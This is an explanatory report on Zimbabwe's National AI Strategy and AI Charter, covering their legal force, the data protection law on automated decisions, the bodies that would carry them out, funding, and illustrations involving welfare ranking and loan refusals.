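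Proportionality is the most important of the principles that have no clear counterpart in the accounts of the Strategy or the Charter. It requires an organisation to show that AI is an appropriate and necessary way to reach a legitimate goal, so the organisation has to consider whether to use AI before considering how to use it well. The Strategy aims to spread AI across most of the economy, which gives officials a reason to skip the question of whether to use it.

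The Recommendation is also more exact about individual decisions. It advises that people should know when AI has informed a decision about them, have access to the reasons for decisions affecting their rights, and be able to put their case to a designated member of staff who can review and correct the decision. That comes close to answering Magaya's question about a remedy, and the Charter could have included it almost unchanged.

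Wanyama, writing for the digital-rights organisation CIPESA, concludes that the Strategy "falls short" of the Recommendation on ethics and privacy. Wanyama wants stronger safeguards before the government brings AI into schools, hospitals and public administration, and clearer policy on data security, intellectual property, algorithmic bias and institutional accountability. Wanyama also contrasts the Recommendation's emphasis on democratic participation with Zimbabwe's investment in opaque systems for monitoring citizens. Digital Watch's *Zimbabwe advances AI national strategy with UNESCO support*, however, describes the Strategy as aligned with the Recommendation.

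Both descriptions can be partly right. The Strategy shares most of the Recommendation's values, and the bias tests and grievance channels that Sagomba describes show that the government had considered some of Wanyama's concerns. But Wanyama is right that shared values are not safeguards, and none of the accounts of the Strategy identifies who must run a test or what happens after a failure. Zimbabwe's score of 0 for governance in the 2024 Global Index on Responsible AI is weaker evidence for Wanyama's case, because it predates the Strategy and so reflects the problem the government started with, not the quality of its plan. Wanyama's criticism also concerns only the Strategy, and the Charter's oversight and complaints arrangements may answer part of it.

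### An illustration: which households receive welfare first

In November 2026, Edgar Moyo, the minister of public service, labour and social welfare, promoted AI for welfare at a UN summit in Baku, Azerbaijan. allAfrica reports Moyo's view that AI could analyse verified beneficiary records, improve case management and anticipate demand for help. Governments could also use climate forecasts to direct aid to vulnerable communities. *Zimbabwe eyes AI-driven public services* (Sibanda, 2026) adds that Moyo hoped to reduce administrative delays so that help arrived on time.

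Moyo did not announce a system that ranks households. The following case is an invented illustration of how the principles might apply to one.

Suppose a drought hits a district where 10,000 households qualify for food aid and the ministry can supply 4,000 of them in the first month. Software gives each household a score based on its size, the ages of its members, any disabilities, past aid and the forecast for local crops. Officials plan to help the households with the highest scores first.

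Under UNESCO's principle of proportionality, the ministry would first compare the software with simpler methods. A published rule that gives priority to households with young children and no wage earner might work nearly as well, and everyone could understand it. If the software were much better or much faster at finding the hungriest families, the ministry would have a good reason to use it.

Inclusion would require a bias test. Officials could visit a random sample of households, judge their need without seeing the software's scores, and then compare their judgments with the scores. Suppose the visits identify 100 households in urgent need in villages with good phone coverage and 100 in villages with poor coverage, and the software has left 20 of the first group and 50 of the second out of its priority group. It misses more urgent cases in the villages with poor coverage, perhaps because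 the ministry's records for remote households are older or incomplete.

The ministry could miss this problem if it checked only whether the software selected the same share of households in both sets of villages. The system might pass that test even if the remote villages were much poorer and should have received a larger share. The choice of test is therefore an ethical decision as well as a technical one. The problem is plausible in Zimbabwe, where, according to Sibanda, the government's 2025 Citizen Satisfaction Survey found delays, unequal access to digital platforms and barriers for people with disabilities.

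To be transparent, the ministry would tell each household that software had helped to rank it, which facts counted most and how to correct them. The notice would be in the household's own language, on paper or through a local official where people have no internet access. The ministry would publish the general criteria and the error rates but keep individual records private. It might also withhold the exact weight of each fact from the public, so that applicants could not easily work out which false answer would raise their score, but an independent auditor would need to see the weights.

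In a human-centric system, welfare officers would decide the final order and could change the software's ranking. The ministry could not visit all 10,000 households within days, so it might send officers to those just below the cut-off and those with missing records. For accountability, it would name an official who answers for the ranking and can suspend the software, and it would require the supplier by contract to fix errors.

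Following ubuntu, the ministry might also involve the villages. Neighbours often know that a family has taken in orphans or lost its cattle before this is recorded in any database. A village meeting could correct the list quickly, but it might favour relatives of the chief or supporters of a political party, so the officers would need to check its changes too. With aid for only 4,000 households, adding one family to the list in the first month means removing another.

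## Is the Charter legally binding, and what law already applies?

Cabinet's approval alone does not let a citizen sue under the Charter or a court fine a company for ignoring it. The approval can bind government officials, who have to follow Cabinet's instructions. Companies and public bodies that use AI already have enforceable duties under the Cyber and Data Protection Act, which is older than both the Charter and the Strategy.

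### Why Cabinet approval does not make law

Tashinga Magaya, a law graduate who founded an AI governance consultancy in Harare, made the central argument in African Law Matters, writing about the Strategy before Cabinet approved the Charter. Magaya argued that because Cabinet has no power to make law, citizens cannot sue under the Strategy, regulators cannot enforce it and companies cannot be fined for departing from it.

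The Government of Zimbabwe's *Constitution of Zimbabwe* (2023), a consolidated text with amendments up to June 2023, gives lawmaking power to Parliament and the President (sections 116 and 117), who can also let other bodies make subordinate legislation, such as a minister's regulations. Section 110(3) lists Cabinet's functions, which do not include making law.

The President signed a constitutional amendment after that edition appeared. Human Rights Watch's *Zimbabwe Constitution Amended to Extend President's Term* (2026) reports that the amendment, signed on 7 July, lengthened presidential terms from five to seven years and ended the election of the president by popular vote. The Anchor's *Constitution Amendment No. 3 Signed Into Law* adds that it moved voter registration to the Registrar-General. None of these changes gives Cabinet the power to make law. The Parliament of Zimbabwe's *Constitution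 of Zimbabwe Amendment (No. 3) Bill* (2026) also quotes section 117 in its opening lines as the source of legislative authority.

Magaya's argument depends on who adopted the Strategy, not on its contents, so it applies equally to the Charter. The argument would fail only if Parliament had enacted the Charter or a minister had issued it as regulations under an existing Act. No report suggests that either has happened.

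Magaya wrote in African Law Matters that the Strategy creates no binding legal obligations for the state or private parties. In the longer Business Times version, Magaya made this claim only about private parties. The narrower claim is safer, because a government policy can have legal consequences for the government itself.

Telecompaper attributed the phrase "binding commitments" to information minister Soda. The phrase could reasonably mean that the government has committed itself, and Cabinet can hold ministries to that commitment. If Soda meant that the Charter by itself imposes legal duties on banks or software companies, the Constitution does not support the claim.

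### What the Charter can require of officials

The Charter has force inside ministries because Cabinet can direct the operations of government. Under section 107 of the Constitution, ministers are accountable to the President, and civil servants can be disciplined for disobeying lawful instructions. The order to appoint AI liaison officers and write implementation plans, which Whitehead reported in December, probably relies on this authority. A permanent secretary who ignored the order could be disciplined, but a member of the public could not go to court merely because a ministry's plan was late.

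Section 107 also requires ministers to answer questions in Parliament about matters they are responsible for. A member could ask why the health ministry had bought diagnostic software without testing it for bias. The question might embarrass the ministry into running the test, but it would not give a misdiagnosed patient a legal remedy.

Cabinet has less control over POTRAZ. Section 6(2) of the Cyber and Data Protection Act protects POTRAZ from direction or control by anyone when it lawfully carries out its data protection functions. The government could use the Charter to send complaints to POTRAZ, but not to dictate how POTRAZ decides a complaint about personal data.

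Government contracts could bind private companies to the Charter's principles. Suppose a ministry buys software for sorting welfare applications and writes the principles into the contract as specific terms, such as a bias test every six months. If the supplier skips a test, the ministry can enforce the contract. A family whose application the software rejected usually could not, because the family is not a party to the contract. Such terms would also cover only companies that sell to the state, and only if officials included them.

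### When a court might consider the Charter

A person harmed by a government decision may also be able to use the constitutional right to administrative justice. Section 68 of the Constitution requires administrative conduct to be lawful, prompt, reasonable, proportionate, impartial and fair. If the conduct harms someone's rights, interests or legitimate expectations, that person is entitled to prompt written reasons. Under the Administrative Justice Act, the High Court can set aside a public authority's decision and tell it to reconsider the matter.

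A legitimate expectation can arise when a public body makes a clear promise or follows a settled practice. If the Charter promised that an official would review every automated refusal of welfare, and a ministry refused a family without that review, the family could argue that the ministry had acted unfairly. The court would be enforcing section 68, using the Charter as evidence of what the ministry had promised. If the family won, the court would probably order the ministry to carry out the review rather than to pay the welfare.

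The argument would be much weaker if the Charter said only that AI should be human-centric, because courts look for a promise precise enough that an official could tell whether they were keeping it. The family would also struggle to rely on a promise in a document the government had not published. No Zimbabwean court is known to have considered this argument for an AI policy, so its prospects are uncertain. Still, it is a good reason not to call the Charter legally irrelevant.

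### Automated decisions under the Cyber and Data Protection Act

The Herald's *Key Highlights from Today’s Post-Cabinet Media Briefing* says that the government's AI Strategy builds on existing statutes, including the Cyber and Data Protection Act and the Postal and Telecommunications Act. The first covers AI systems that use personal data, though neither Act is specific to AI.

The most relevant provision of the *Cyber and Data Protection Act* (2021) is section 25, which gives people a right to be free of decisions "based solely on automated processing", including profiling, if those decisions have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way. The Act does not define profiling. MISA borrows the definition in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which describes profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for example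 to predict their reliability or economic situation. Credit scoring fits this definition well.

Under Section 25's two exceptions, an organisation may make a fully automated decision if the person has consented to it or if the decision is based on "a provision established by law". The second exception matters most to government offices. Since the Charter is not law, a ministry should not be able to cite it, or the Strategy, as permission to let software decide alone.

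The word "solely" could also let organisations avoid the rule. A bank could have an employee click "confirm" on each refusal and then argue that a person had made the decision. The Act does not specify how much judgment the employee must exercise. It also does not expressly give people a right to an explanation of an automated decision, or to human review of a decision they consented to have automated.

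Other sections apply whether or not a person takes part in the decision. Organisations must process data fairly and transparently, keep it accurate and be able to show the people concerned that they comply. Section 20 requires an organisation to notify POTRAZ before it starts any wholly or partly automated processing, and section 23 requires POTRAZ to keep a register of such processing that the public can inspect. Together, these sections could give Zimbabwe something close to a public register of the AI systems that use personal data. However, POTRAZ may exempt some categories of processing from notification, and an entry describing a system's purpose would say little about how well the system works.

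Sources disagree about when the Act took effect. Magaya says it was enacted on 3 December 2021 and commenced on 11 March 2022. Mondaq's *Reviewing the Data Protection Act in Zimbabwe* says it took effect on 3 December, the day the government published it in the official gazette. *Cyber and Data Protection Act of Zimbabwe* (Mutiro and Saki, 2024) says it became law that day. The December date has somewhat better support, because the Act does not specify a later one and Zimbabwean statutes ordinarily take effect on publication. Either way, the Act was in force well before the Strategy.

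### Licences and data protection officers

Section 32 of the Act allows the ICT minister to make regulations in consultation with POTRAZ. The minister did so in the Government of Zimbabwe's *Statutory Instrument 155 of 2024* (2024), published on 13 September 2024. A statutory instrument is a set of rules that a minister makes under an Act. Unlike the Charter, it has the force of law as long as it stays within the powers that Act gives the minister.

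The instrument requires organisations that decide how and why to process personal data to get a licence from POTRAZ. Licences last 12 months and come in four tiers, from organisations that hold data on 50 to 1,000 people up to those that hold data on more than 500,000. These organisations must also appoint a data protection officer, who monitors compliance, trains staff and answers requests from the public. Household use is exempt. Law enforcement bodies and people processing data for journalistic, historical or archival purposes don't need a licence, but they must register and follow the Act's principles.

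The rules cover the government as well as business. The application form has a box for government departments and ministries, and Midweek Watch's *Zimbabwe launches inaugural data controller licensing regime* lists government agencies alongside banks, telecommunications companies and hospitals. A ministry may therefore need both a data protection officer under the instrument and an AI liaison officer under the Charter. It could appoint the same person to both jobs, but only the data protection officer's duties are set by law.

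The instrument's text matters more than the ICT minister's description of it, which is too narrow. According to Zawya's *The Cyber and Data Protection Regulations in Zimbabwe*, the press reported early on that the minister, Mavetera, had said churches and even WhatsApp group administrators would need licences. Mavetera denied saying so and said the rules applied only to commercial or business use. But DLA Piper's *Data Protection in Zimbabwe* explains that commercial gain is only one of several reasons someone may need a licence. Another is deciding what data to collect, so a large church with a membership database could well be covered.

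The Act and the instrument criminalise several kinds of conduct. Zimbabwean law sets fines by reference to a standard scale, so the government can update the amounts without amending each Act.

| Conduct | Where the penalty appears | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Processing sensitive data without written consent or another lawful ground | Act, section 33 | Level 11 fine, seven years in prison, or both |
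| Processing data unfairly or failing to keep it accurate | Act, section 33 | The same |
| Making a fully automated decision with legal effects, without consent or a legal basis | Instrument, section 10 | The same |
| Processing data without a required licence | Instrument, sections 3 and 4 | The same |
| Failing to report a data breach to POTRAZ within 24 hours | Instrument, section 17 | The same |
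| Failing to appoint a data protection officer | Instrument, section 12 | Level 7 fine, two years in prison, or both |

The offence in the third row fills a gap in the Act, whose own list of offences leaves out section 25. Section 25 covers decisions that have legal effects or affect someone in a similarly significant way, but the minister's offence for adults' data covers only those with legal effects. An organisation could therefore violate someone's right under section 25 without committing this offence. A company facing prosecution might also argue that the minister had no authority to create the offence, since section 32 does not mention offences. The instrument is stricter for children. It forbids automated decisions that affect their rights, with no exception for consent.

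### Enforcement so far

The instrument gave existing organisations 90 days, until December 2024, to appoint a data protection officer and six months, until March 2025, to apply for a licence. *D-Day for Businesses in Zimbabwe* (Pindula News, 2025) covered the licensing deadline. At the launch of the licensing system, Mavetera told organisations that compliance was a statutory obligation.

More than a year later, Magaya found few visible enforcement actions and wrote that many organisations did not know that the Act's rules on automated decisions applied to them. Magaya's consultancy sells compliance advice and so benefits from such concerns, but the wording of section 25 supports the warning. The lack of visible cases does not prove that enforcement is weak, because POTRAZ could be settling complaints privately, and new regulators often begin with training and licensing. Figures on complaints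 received, investigations completed and prosecutions would be better evidence.

The design of the law may also slow enforcement. The Act lists investigating complaints and requesting documents among POTRAZ's functions, but not imposing fines. The penalties in the table require a conviction, so POTRAZ needs prosecutors to take up a case and win it in court.

### An illustration: a bank's software refuses a loan

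Suppose a market trader in Gweru applies for a US$2,000 loan through a privately owned bank's app. Software scores the application using the trader's repayment history, income, age and marital status, and refuses it within seconds without any employee looking at it. The trader believes the bank's records wrongly show a default on an earlier loan.

The trader could try the Charter's complaints process, which might lead the bank to apologize or reconsider, especially if it wants good relations with the government. But it's not known whether the process covers private banks, and without a law behind it, nobody could force the bank to take part.

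Under the Act, the trader could start by writing to the bank's data protection officer. Section 14 entitles the trader to know how the bank uses their information, to see the data it holds and to have false information corrected or deleted. The right to correction is probably the most useful, because if the default is an error, the bank has to correct it, and the trader can apply again with a better record. The Act does not expressly require the bank to reconsider the first application.

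The trader could also object under section 25. The software made the decision alone, so the objection depends on whether the refusal has legal effects or affects the trader in a similarly significant way. It may have no legal effects, because the trader had no right to the loan, but it could still affect the trader significantly, for instance if the shop could not buy stock without the loan. The GDPR gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a decision that its equivalent rule covers. A Zimbabwean court might follow that example, since Mutiro and Saki describe European-style legislation as the bedrock of the Act. But the bank would have a reasonable defence to a criminal charge under the instrument, where only legal effects count.

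The bank's best defence is consent. The app probably asked the trader to accept its terms, which may have included automated decisions. The Act defines consent as specific, unequivocal, freely given and informed. A mention of "data processing" on page nine of the terms would fit that definition poorly. A separate screen explaining that software would decide, with an option to apply at a branch instead, would be much stronger evidence of consent. If the consent is valid, the trader loses the protection of section 25 and has no express right to human review.

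The bank also generally needs written consent to use much of the data, because section 11 of the Act requires it for sensitive data, which includes financial and employment history, age, gender and marital status. The trader can withdraw that consent at any time, free of charge, but this would do little to help them get the loan, since few banks lend to someone whose repayment history they cannot see. If the bank never got written consent and no exception applies, it may have committed an offence under the Act, which would make the missing consent a stronger ground for complaint than the automation.

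If the bank does not answer, the trader can complain to POTRAZ, which must investigate and respond. POTRAZ could ask the bank for its records of consent and perhaps the documents describing how the software works. The Act does not expressly empower POTRAZ to make the bank lend, reconsider or pay compensation. The trader can appeal POTRAZ's decision to the Administrative Court under section 34.

The Constitution gives the trader less help against the bank than against a government office. Section 68 covers administrative conduct, which probably excludes an ordinary commercial decision by a private bank, though a state-owned bank might be treated differently. Section 62 is more promising because it gives people access to information held by anyone, including private companies, when they need it to exercise or protect a right. The trader could use it to ask for the reasons behind the score if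 there were signs of unlawful discrimination, such as better scores for married applicants with the same income. The bank would probably reply that the details of its scoring model are confidential.

Section 68 would help if POTRAZ handled the complaint badly. POTRAZ is a public body, so it has to act promptly and fairly, and the trader would have an enforceable right to written reasons if POTRAZ dropped the case. The trader would still have no clear right to an explanation from the bank.

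### Plans for an AI statute

Around the middle of 2026, Magaya urged the government to introduce an AI Bill within 12 to 18 months, or by the end of 2027 at the latest. The Bill would also give the proposed regulator the legal basis it lacks. Before the Bill is drafted, Magaya wants the ICT ministry and POTRAZ to publish a comparison of what the Strategy promises with what the Cyber and Data Protection Act already requires. That would be a sensible first step, since the loan example shows that some gaps are narrow and others are wide.

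No draft AI Bill is known to have appeared by early December 2026. President Mnangagwa announced the government's legislative plans when he opened a new session of Parliament in late September. He said that work was under way on a Small and Medium Enterprises Amendment Bill, according to the text of the speech in The Zimbabwean's *President's State of the Nation Address and Legislative Agenda* (2026). It is unconfirmed whether the session's full list of Bills includes one on AI.

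The government could make parts of the Charter binding sooner. Section 32 of the Act specifically allows regulations on how people exercise their rights over automated decisions. The ICT minister could use it to require banks to tell customers when software has refused them and to offer a review by an employee authorised to change the decision. Parliament would not need to pass a new Act, but the regulations would have to stay within the existing one.

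POTRAZ can attach conditions to the licences that organisations need to process personal data, such as a yearly bias test for lenders that score customers automatically. It can also approve codes of conduct, which the Act calls "Data Use Charters". A bankers' association could turn the national Charter's principles into detailed lending rules and submit them for approval. The instrument requires POTRAZ to check whether a code includes suitable ways to monitor its members, but neither the instrument nor the Act makes breaking a code an offence in itself.

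All these measures would apply only to personal data. An app that predicts rainfall from satellite images can ruin a farmer's season with a wrong forecast even if it processes no personal data, so rules for its accuracy would have to come from another law.

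## Who will carry out the Charter, and with what means?

The ICT ministry leads the Strategy, and every ministry and agency now has to appoint an AI liaison officer and plan how it will apply the Charter. The Strategy proposes new bodies to direct, manage and regulate the work, but none is known to have been fully operating by early December 2026. No budget is known for the Strategy or the Charter.

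### The bodies and their tasks

No report describes duties for particular bodies under the Charter, apart from the order to appoint liaison officers. The other tasks in the table come from accounts of the Strategy and from existing law.

| Body | Task | Status by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Council | Sets strategic direction and oversees annual reviews | No appointments known |
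| AI Strategy Implementation Office | Coordinates, carries out and monitors the work from day to day | The government was setting it up in June |
| Technical Working Groups | Advise and help with projects | No members known |
| National Digital Regulatory Committee | Deals with AI regulation, data governance, cybersecurity and digital trust | Terms of reference complete or nearly so in June; no appointments known |
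| POTRAZ | Regulates telecommunications and data protection; would run the sandbox | Operating |
| AI liaison officers | Duties unconfirmed | Ministries and agencies under orders to appoint them |

The Implementation Office seems to be the furthest along of the new bodies. *AI challenge to drive Zimbabwe's digital transformation* (Zhakata, 2026) reported in June that the government was setting it up inside the ICT ministry. That matches the plan Cabinet announced in October 2025.

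There is less evidence of work on the National AI Council than on the committee or the office. According to The Herald's *New AI strategy positions Zimbabwe for innovation, sovereignty and Vision 2030*, ICT minister Mavetera named the council at the March launch as the body responsible for oversight. But The Herald's *Zim unveils home‑grown National AI Strategy* quotes the minister listing the committee, the office and the working groups, but not a council. Neither Made's report of the October briefing nor the accounts of Mavetera's June progress report mention it. The speakers may only have been shortening the list.

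Two accounts of the June meeting differ over the Regulatory Committee's terms of reference, the document that defines its job. Zhakata wrote that the government had finalised them, while Chuma quoted Mavetera as saying they were "now being finalised". The direct quotation is the better evidence. Zhakata and Chuma both wrote that appointments would follow soon.

The number of working groups is also uncertain. The OECD's summary, *Zimbabwe National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2026–2030*, describes a set of groups for different sectors of the economy, which could mean about a dozen. Magaya, in the longer version of the African Law Matters essay, places them under the Strategy's six pillars. According to MISA Zimbabwe, the groups would include independent experts, but the Implementation Office would manage them, and they would have no power to decide on policy, regulation or spending.

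### Who reports to whom

The accounts conflict most over the Regulatory Committee. Cabinet's October briefing placed it under POTRAZ, and ITWeb Africa wrote in March that it would report to POTRAZ. But according to MISA Zimbabwe's analysis of July 2026, the President chairs the committee, the ICT ministry is its secretariat, and POTRAZ houses a separate steering committee. It would be odd for a committee chaired by the President to report to a regulator whose board the President appoints.

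One possible explanation is that POTRAZ would provide the committee with offices and staff without controlling it. Another is that MISA Zimbabwe's description of the committee actually fits the National AI Council, which its analysis doesn't mention. According to MISA Zimbabwe, the committee has the final say on policy direction, but the OECD's summary assigns that role to the council. The committee's terms of reference would probably settle the question, but no published copy is known.

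MISA Zimbabwe accepts that there is good reason for central control. AI affects almost every ministry, and ministries acting separately might buy incompatible systems or set contradictory rules. Dennis Magaya, chairman of the AI Institute Africa (not the essayist Tashinga Magaya), told ITWeb Africa that the Strategy's strong governance structure and national coordination could help public institutions agree on priorities.

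The disadvantage is that the same chain of authority would set policy, carry it out and regulate the results. MISA Zimbabwe warns that "oversight may become internal rather than independent". Suppose the health ministry introduced diagnostic software as a presidential project, and doctors found that it missed many cases of tuberculosis. A committee chaired by the President would have to decide whether to stop the President's own project. The conflict would be weaker if the committee answered to POTRAZ, but it would remain. allAfrica reported that the President had appointed a new 11-member POTRAZ board in March 2026, days before the Strategy's launch.

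### POTRAZ's overlapping duties

Under the Strategy, POTRAZ would run the sandbox and, by most accounts, regulate AI, in addition to its present work. Tashinga Magaya warns that this could create a "super-regulator", a concern that MISA Zimbabwe and other civil society groups raised in 2021 during the debate over the data protection law.

For example, POTRAZ might admit a lending app to the sandbox and relax some rules for it. If a borrower then complained that the app had misused personal data, POTRAZ would have to investigate a product it had chosen and supervised. Magaya suggests either giving AI oversight to a dedicated body or dividing POTRAZ into units with separate duties and protected budgets. Separate units would be cheaper and quicker to set up, but they would still answer to the same board.

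The case for using POTRAZ is that it has staff, legal powers and some experience. By December 2025 it had licensed 880 organisations to handle personal data, according to Zhakata's *POTRAZ cracks down on data protection compliance*. That is a start, but probably a small share of the organisations that need a licence, since the requirement begins at data on 50 people and so covers many schools, clinics and shops. Post on Sunday (2026) reported that the regulator's director-general, Gift Machengete, said in April 2026 that the era of passive compliance was over.

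A Bill to amend the telecommunications law could make POTRAZ less independent. MISA Zimbabwe says the Postal and Telecommunications Amendment Bill, 2025 would let the ICT minister appoint the board after consulting the President and issue binding "policy directions" in the national interest. The Cyber and Data Protection Act protects POTRAZ's data protection work from outside direction, so Parliament would need to make clear that the new power does not cover that work.

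The Bill would also extend POTRAZ's responsibilities to digital platforms, where they could overlap with those of the Broadcasting Authority of Zimbabwe. If a streaming service carried an AI-generated news bulletin, both regulators might claim the case, or each might leave it to the other.

### AI liaison officers and ministry plans

The order that Whitehead reported on 4 December is the first known step to apply the Charter across the government. It requires each ministry or agency to name an officer and write its own plan. It is unconfirmed who issued the order, when the plans are due, what the officers must do, or whether ministries face any consequence for missing the deadline. The ICT ministry is a likely source because it leads the Strategy, but the Office of the President and Cabinet has more authority over other ministries.

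It is also unclear which bodies the order covers. For example, city councils run many urban clinics, but a council is not a ministry or, in the ordinary sense, an agency of one. If the order doesn't cover councils, a patient's protection could depend on who owns the clinic.

A ministry could give the job to an existing IT manager within days and at no extra salary, but the manager might then have to question software they had chosen. A legal or policy official would be more independent of the purchase but might not notice a technical fault. Whoever gets the job will need access to the permanent secretary, because a junior officer would struggle to stop a project that senior officials want.

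A useful plan would start with a list of the AI systems the ministry already uses, including AI features in ordinary office software. The ministry could record what each system does, whom it affects, who is responsible for it and when someone last tested it. The plan could then set out which systems need stricter checks and what those checks would cost.

The welfare ministry could also use its plan to show whether AI improves its services, by recording how long families wait for aid before and after it starts using the software. This would be a better measure than the government's 2025 Citizen Satisfaction Survey, which Sibanda reports produced an overall index of 65.31%, because a single score for all public services is too general to show the effect of one system.

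Some institutions may write their own, more detailed policies. At the June meeting, Gilford Tapera Hapanyengwi, ICT director of the Zimbabwe Council for Higher Education, called on educational institutions to develop policies based on the Strategy's six pillars. This could suit universities because they need rules on students' use of chatbots, which a ministry plan might not cover in detail.

### The complaints process

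All that is known about the complaints process is that the Charter sets one up for the development and use of AI, as Telecompaper reported from The Herald. The following points are unknown:

- whether only the person affected may complain, or an organisation may complain for a group
- whether private companies have to take part
- who receives a complaint, who decides it and who hears an appeal
- how long each step may take, and whether complaining costs anything
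- whether people can complain on paper and in their own language
- whether the deciding body can order an explanation, a new decision, compensation or the suspension of a system

The choice of body matters. Suppose fraud-detection software at a government pension office flags a retired nurse in Gwanda, and the office stops the nurse's pension.

The office's AI liaison officer would be the quickest person to ask. The officer could see from the file that the software had confused two people with the same name, and ask a manager to restore the pension that week. But the officer works for the office that made the mistake, and may be reluctant to report that the software has made the same error hundreds of times.

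POTRAZ is separate from the pension office and could investigate how the office used the nurse's data and look for a pattern in complaints from different offices. However, the Cyber and Data Protection Act does not expressly let POTRAZ order the office to resume payments, so the nurse might win the argument and still have to wait for the money.

The Regulatory Committee could examine the software's use across the government, but no statute lets it demand records from a private supplier. If the President does chair the committee, it would also be poorly suited to handling a dispute over one person's pension.

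The telecommunications amendment Bill would, if passed, create a statutory Complaints Tribunal. MISA Zimbabwe describes the tribunal as a way to settle disputes in the telecommunications sector and does not connect it with AI. The government could ask Parliament to widen the tribunal's role to cover AI, but its members would then need to understand pensions, loans and medical software as well as phone contracts.

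The most practical arrangement with the existing bodies would be for the liaison officer to answer complaints first and for POTRAZ to hear appeals involving personal data. Another body would still have to handle complaints about systems that use no personal data, such as a faulty flood forecasting system.

### Money

Magaya's main criticism of the Strategy's delivery is that the government has published no implementation budget. It has not said how much the five flagship initiatives or the planned data centres would cost. Magaya considers this especially serious because Zimbabwe has an unstable currency and has fallen behind on its foreign debt, which makes it harder to borrow for large projects.

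The government came closest to a reply in June, when Minister Mavetera said that "the Government cannot achieve this transformation alone" and called on industry to provide investment and access to markets, Zhakata reported. This identifies a source of money but not an amount. Industry funding also suits the Strategy better than the Charter. A company might pay to develop a crop-forecasting app it can sell, but it has little reason to pay for an office that investigates complaints about the app.

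Treasury's plans for 2027 include AI. At a finance ministry planning workshop, the deputy minister, Kudakwashe David Mnangagwa, said the finance minister wanted AI treated as an urgent short-term priority, according to The Zimbabwe Mail's *Treasury Targets AI, Accountability and SOE Reform for 2027* (2026). He was referring to the ministry's own use of AI, and no 2027 allocation for the Strategy or the Charter is known.

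The deputy minister also asked for closer links between plans, budgets and performance indicators through programme-based budgeting, which funds a programme, such as AI literacy, and sets results it must achieve. Applying this method to the whole Strategy would answer much of Magaya's criticism. But it would depend on reliable figures, and the deputy minister listed project monitoring and the quality of performance data among the weaknesses to be corrected.

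The telecommunications amendment Bill could provide another source of funding. According to MISA Zimbabwe, it would give the ICT ministry 10% of the Universal Service Fund for "government infrastructure and policy initiatives". The ministry could probably use its share for AI work, but the fund would have less money to bring the internet to underserved communities, which the Strategy hopes to include.

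The Charter should cost far less to carry out than the Strategy. It needs people who can examine software, test it for bias and answer complaints, but not a top-grade data centre. A ministry could begin by listing its systems and naming someone responsible for each, mostly with the staff it has. Lack of money is therefore a better excuse for delaying the data centres than for delaying these first steps.

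### Staff

Skilled people may be harder to find than money. ITWeb Africa reports a serious loss of IT professionals to better jobs abroad, and the government will be competing with banks, phone companies and foreign employers for those who remain. There is no known figure for how many officials are trained to assess AI.

The Strategy includes a programme, "Come Home to Build", to attract qualified Zimbabweans back from abroad. Magaya, who studied law and technology in the Netherlands and returned to Harare, saw no sign of it operating by mid-2026. Recruiting people like Magaya could be a fairly cheap way to find reviewers, since many have already trained at foreign universities.

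Magaya also argues that the country is training engineers when it should be training lawyers, judges and compliance officers. The country surely needs both, but Magaya has a point when it comes to the Charter. An engineer can find that a welfare system makes more mistakes about rural families, but someone else has to decide whether the difference is unfair and what the ministry owes those families. POTRAZ has supported training for data protection professionals, some of whom could take on this work.

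### Electricity, internet and computing

Power cuts have led IT and telecommunications companies to rely on solar panels and batteries, ITWeb Africa reported in March. A large data centre runs around the clock, so it would need a protected electricity supply or expensive backup. A ministry can avoid some of this problem by renting computing power abroad, but that conflicts with the Strategy's aim of keeping Zimbabwean data under national control.

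Ayodele Odusola, who heads the UN Development Programme's office in Zimbabwe, pointed to the same problem on a smaller scale in *Zimbabwe's AI Moment* (2025), writing that many rural schools have neither electricity nor internet access. They could not use an AI teaching tool even if the government gave it to them free.

Estimates of internet use vary widely. *Zimbabwe Targets AI-Driven Growth Under New National Strategy* (Kassouwi, 2026) cites the International Telecommunication Union's figure that 58.4% of the population did not use the internet in 2024, leaving 41.6% online. That is close to the 38.4% that Msonza gives for January 2025. POTRAZ reported 73.3% for the end of 2023, probably because it counted subscriptions, and one person can have several. The lower figures are a better guide to how many people could use an online complaints form.

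The UN's 2024 E-Government Development Index ranked Zimbabwe 149th of 193 countries, but it predates the Strategy. The UN publishes the index every two years, so the 2026 edition will be a better guide to the country's current position.

The Strategy includes plans for more high-performance computing, shared data standards and support centres to help different sectors maintain their AI systems. The centres could especially help small agencies that cannot afford their own specialists. Private companies may supply some of the computing power. The Zimbabwe Mail reported in November that Cassava, a technology company founded by the Zimbabwean businessman Strive Masiyiwa, planned a US$720 million expansion in Africa with 12,000 Nvidia AI chips. Zimbabwe's share is not known.

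Good data matters as much as fast chips, and some of it depends on donors. Odusola writes that the UN Development Programme has supported 30 automatic weather stations in 13 districts. A drought forecast for a district without a station would have to rely more on satellites and measurements from elsewhere, and would probably be less accurate.

### What the government has delivered

At the launch in March 2026, Mavetera promised five initiatives "within the first 18 months", according to Zimbabwe Now's *Zimbabwe Launches National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*. If the 18 months began at the launch, they end in mid-September 2027, and almost half of that time had passed by early December 2026.

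The Grand Challenge competition is the only one of the five known to have started. Its practical programme, the AI for Impact Challenge, was due in Mutare in late July, but no results are known. There is no report that the data platform, the innovation fund, the sandbox or the literacy campaign has opened. Some may have begun without publicity, and a national data platform could easily take more than nine months to prepare.

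The government has made more visible progress on rules and administration, including the Charter, the order on liaison officers and the first steps towards the Implementation Office. In June, Mavetera also pointed to a new National Innovation Acceleration Centre, meant to connect inventors with organisations that could use their ideas.

The public has to piece together what progress has been made from speeches and news reports. In African Law Matters, Magaya complained that there was no public dashboard, a page showing what the government had finished and what was late, and proposed one that would be updated every three months. Mavetera agreed in June that the Strategy should be judged by its implementation and said that the necessary structures were taking shape, but did not say how the public could follow their progress.

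According to the OECD's summary, the Strategy does provide for such information, through performance indicators, regular reporting, public dashboards and annual reviews. Magaya's criticism is therefore about delivery, since no dashboard is known to have appeared by early December. A first annual review would be due around March 2027 if the government counts from the launch.

The Implementation Office would coordinate both the work and this monitoring, so it would be reporting on its own performance. The National AI Council is supposed to check that work by overseeing the annual reviews, so its appointment is more urgent than ministers imply by leaving it off their lists. The Auditor-General, who audits public bodies and reports to Parliament, could provide a more independent check on the spending.

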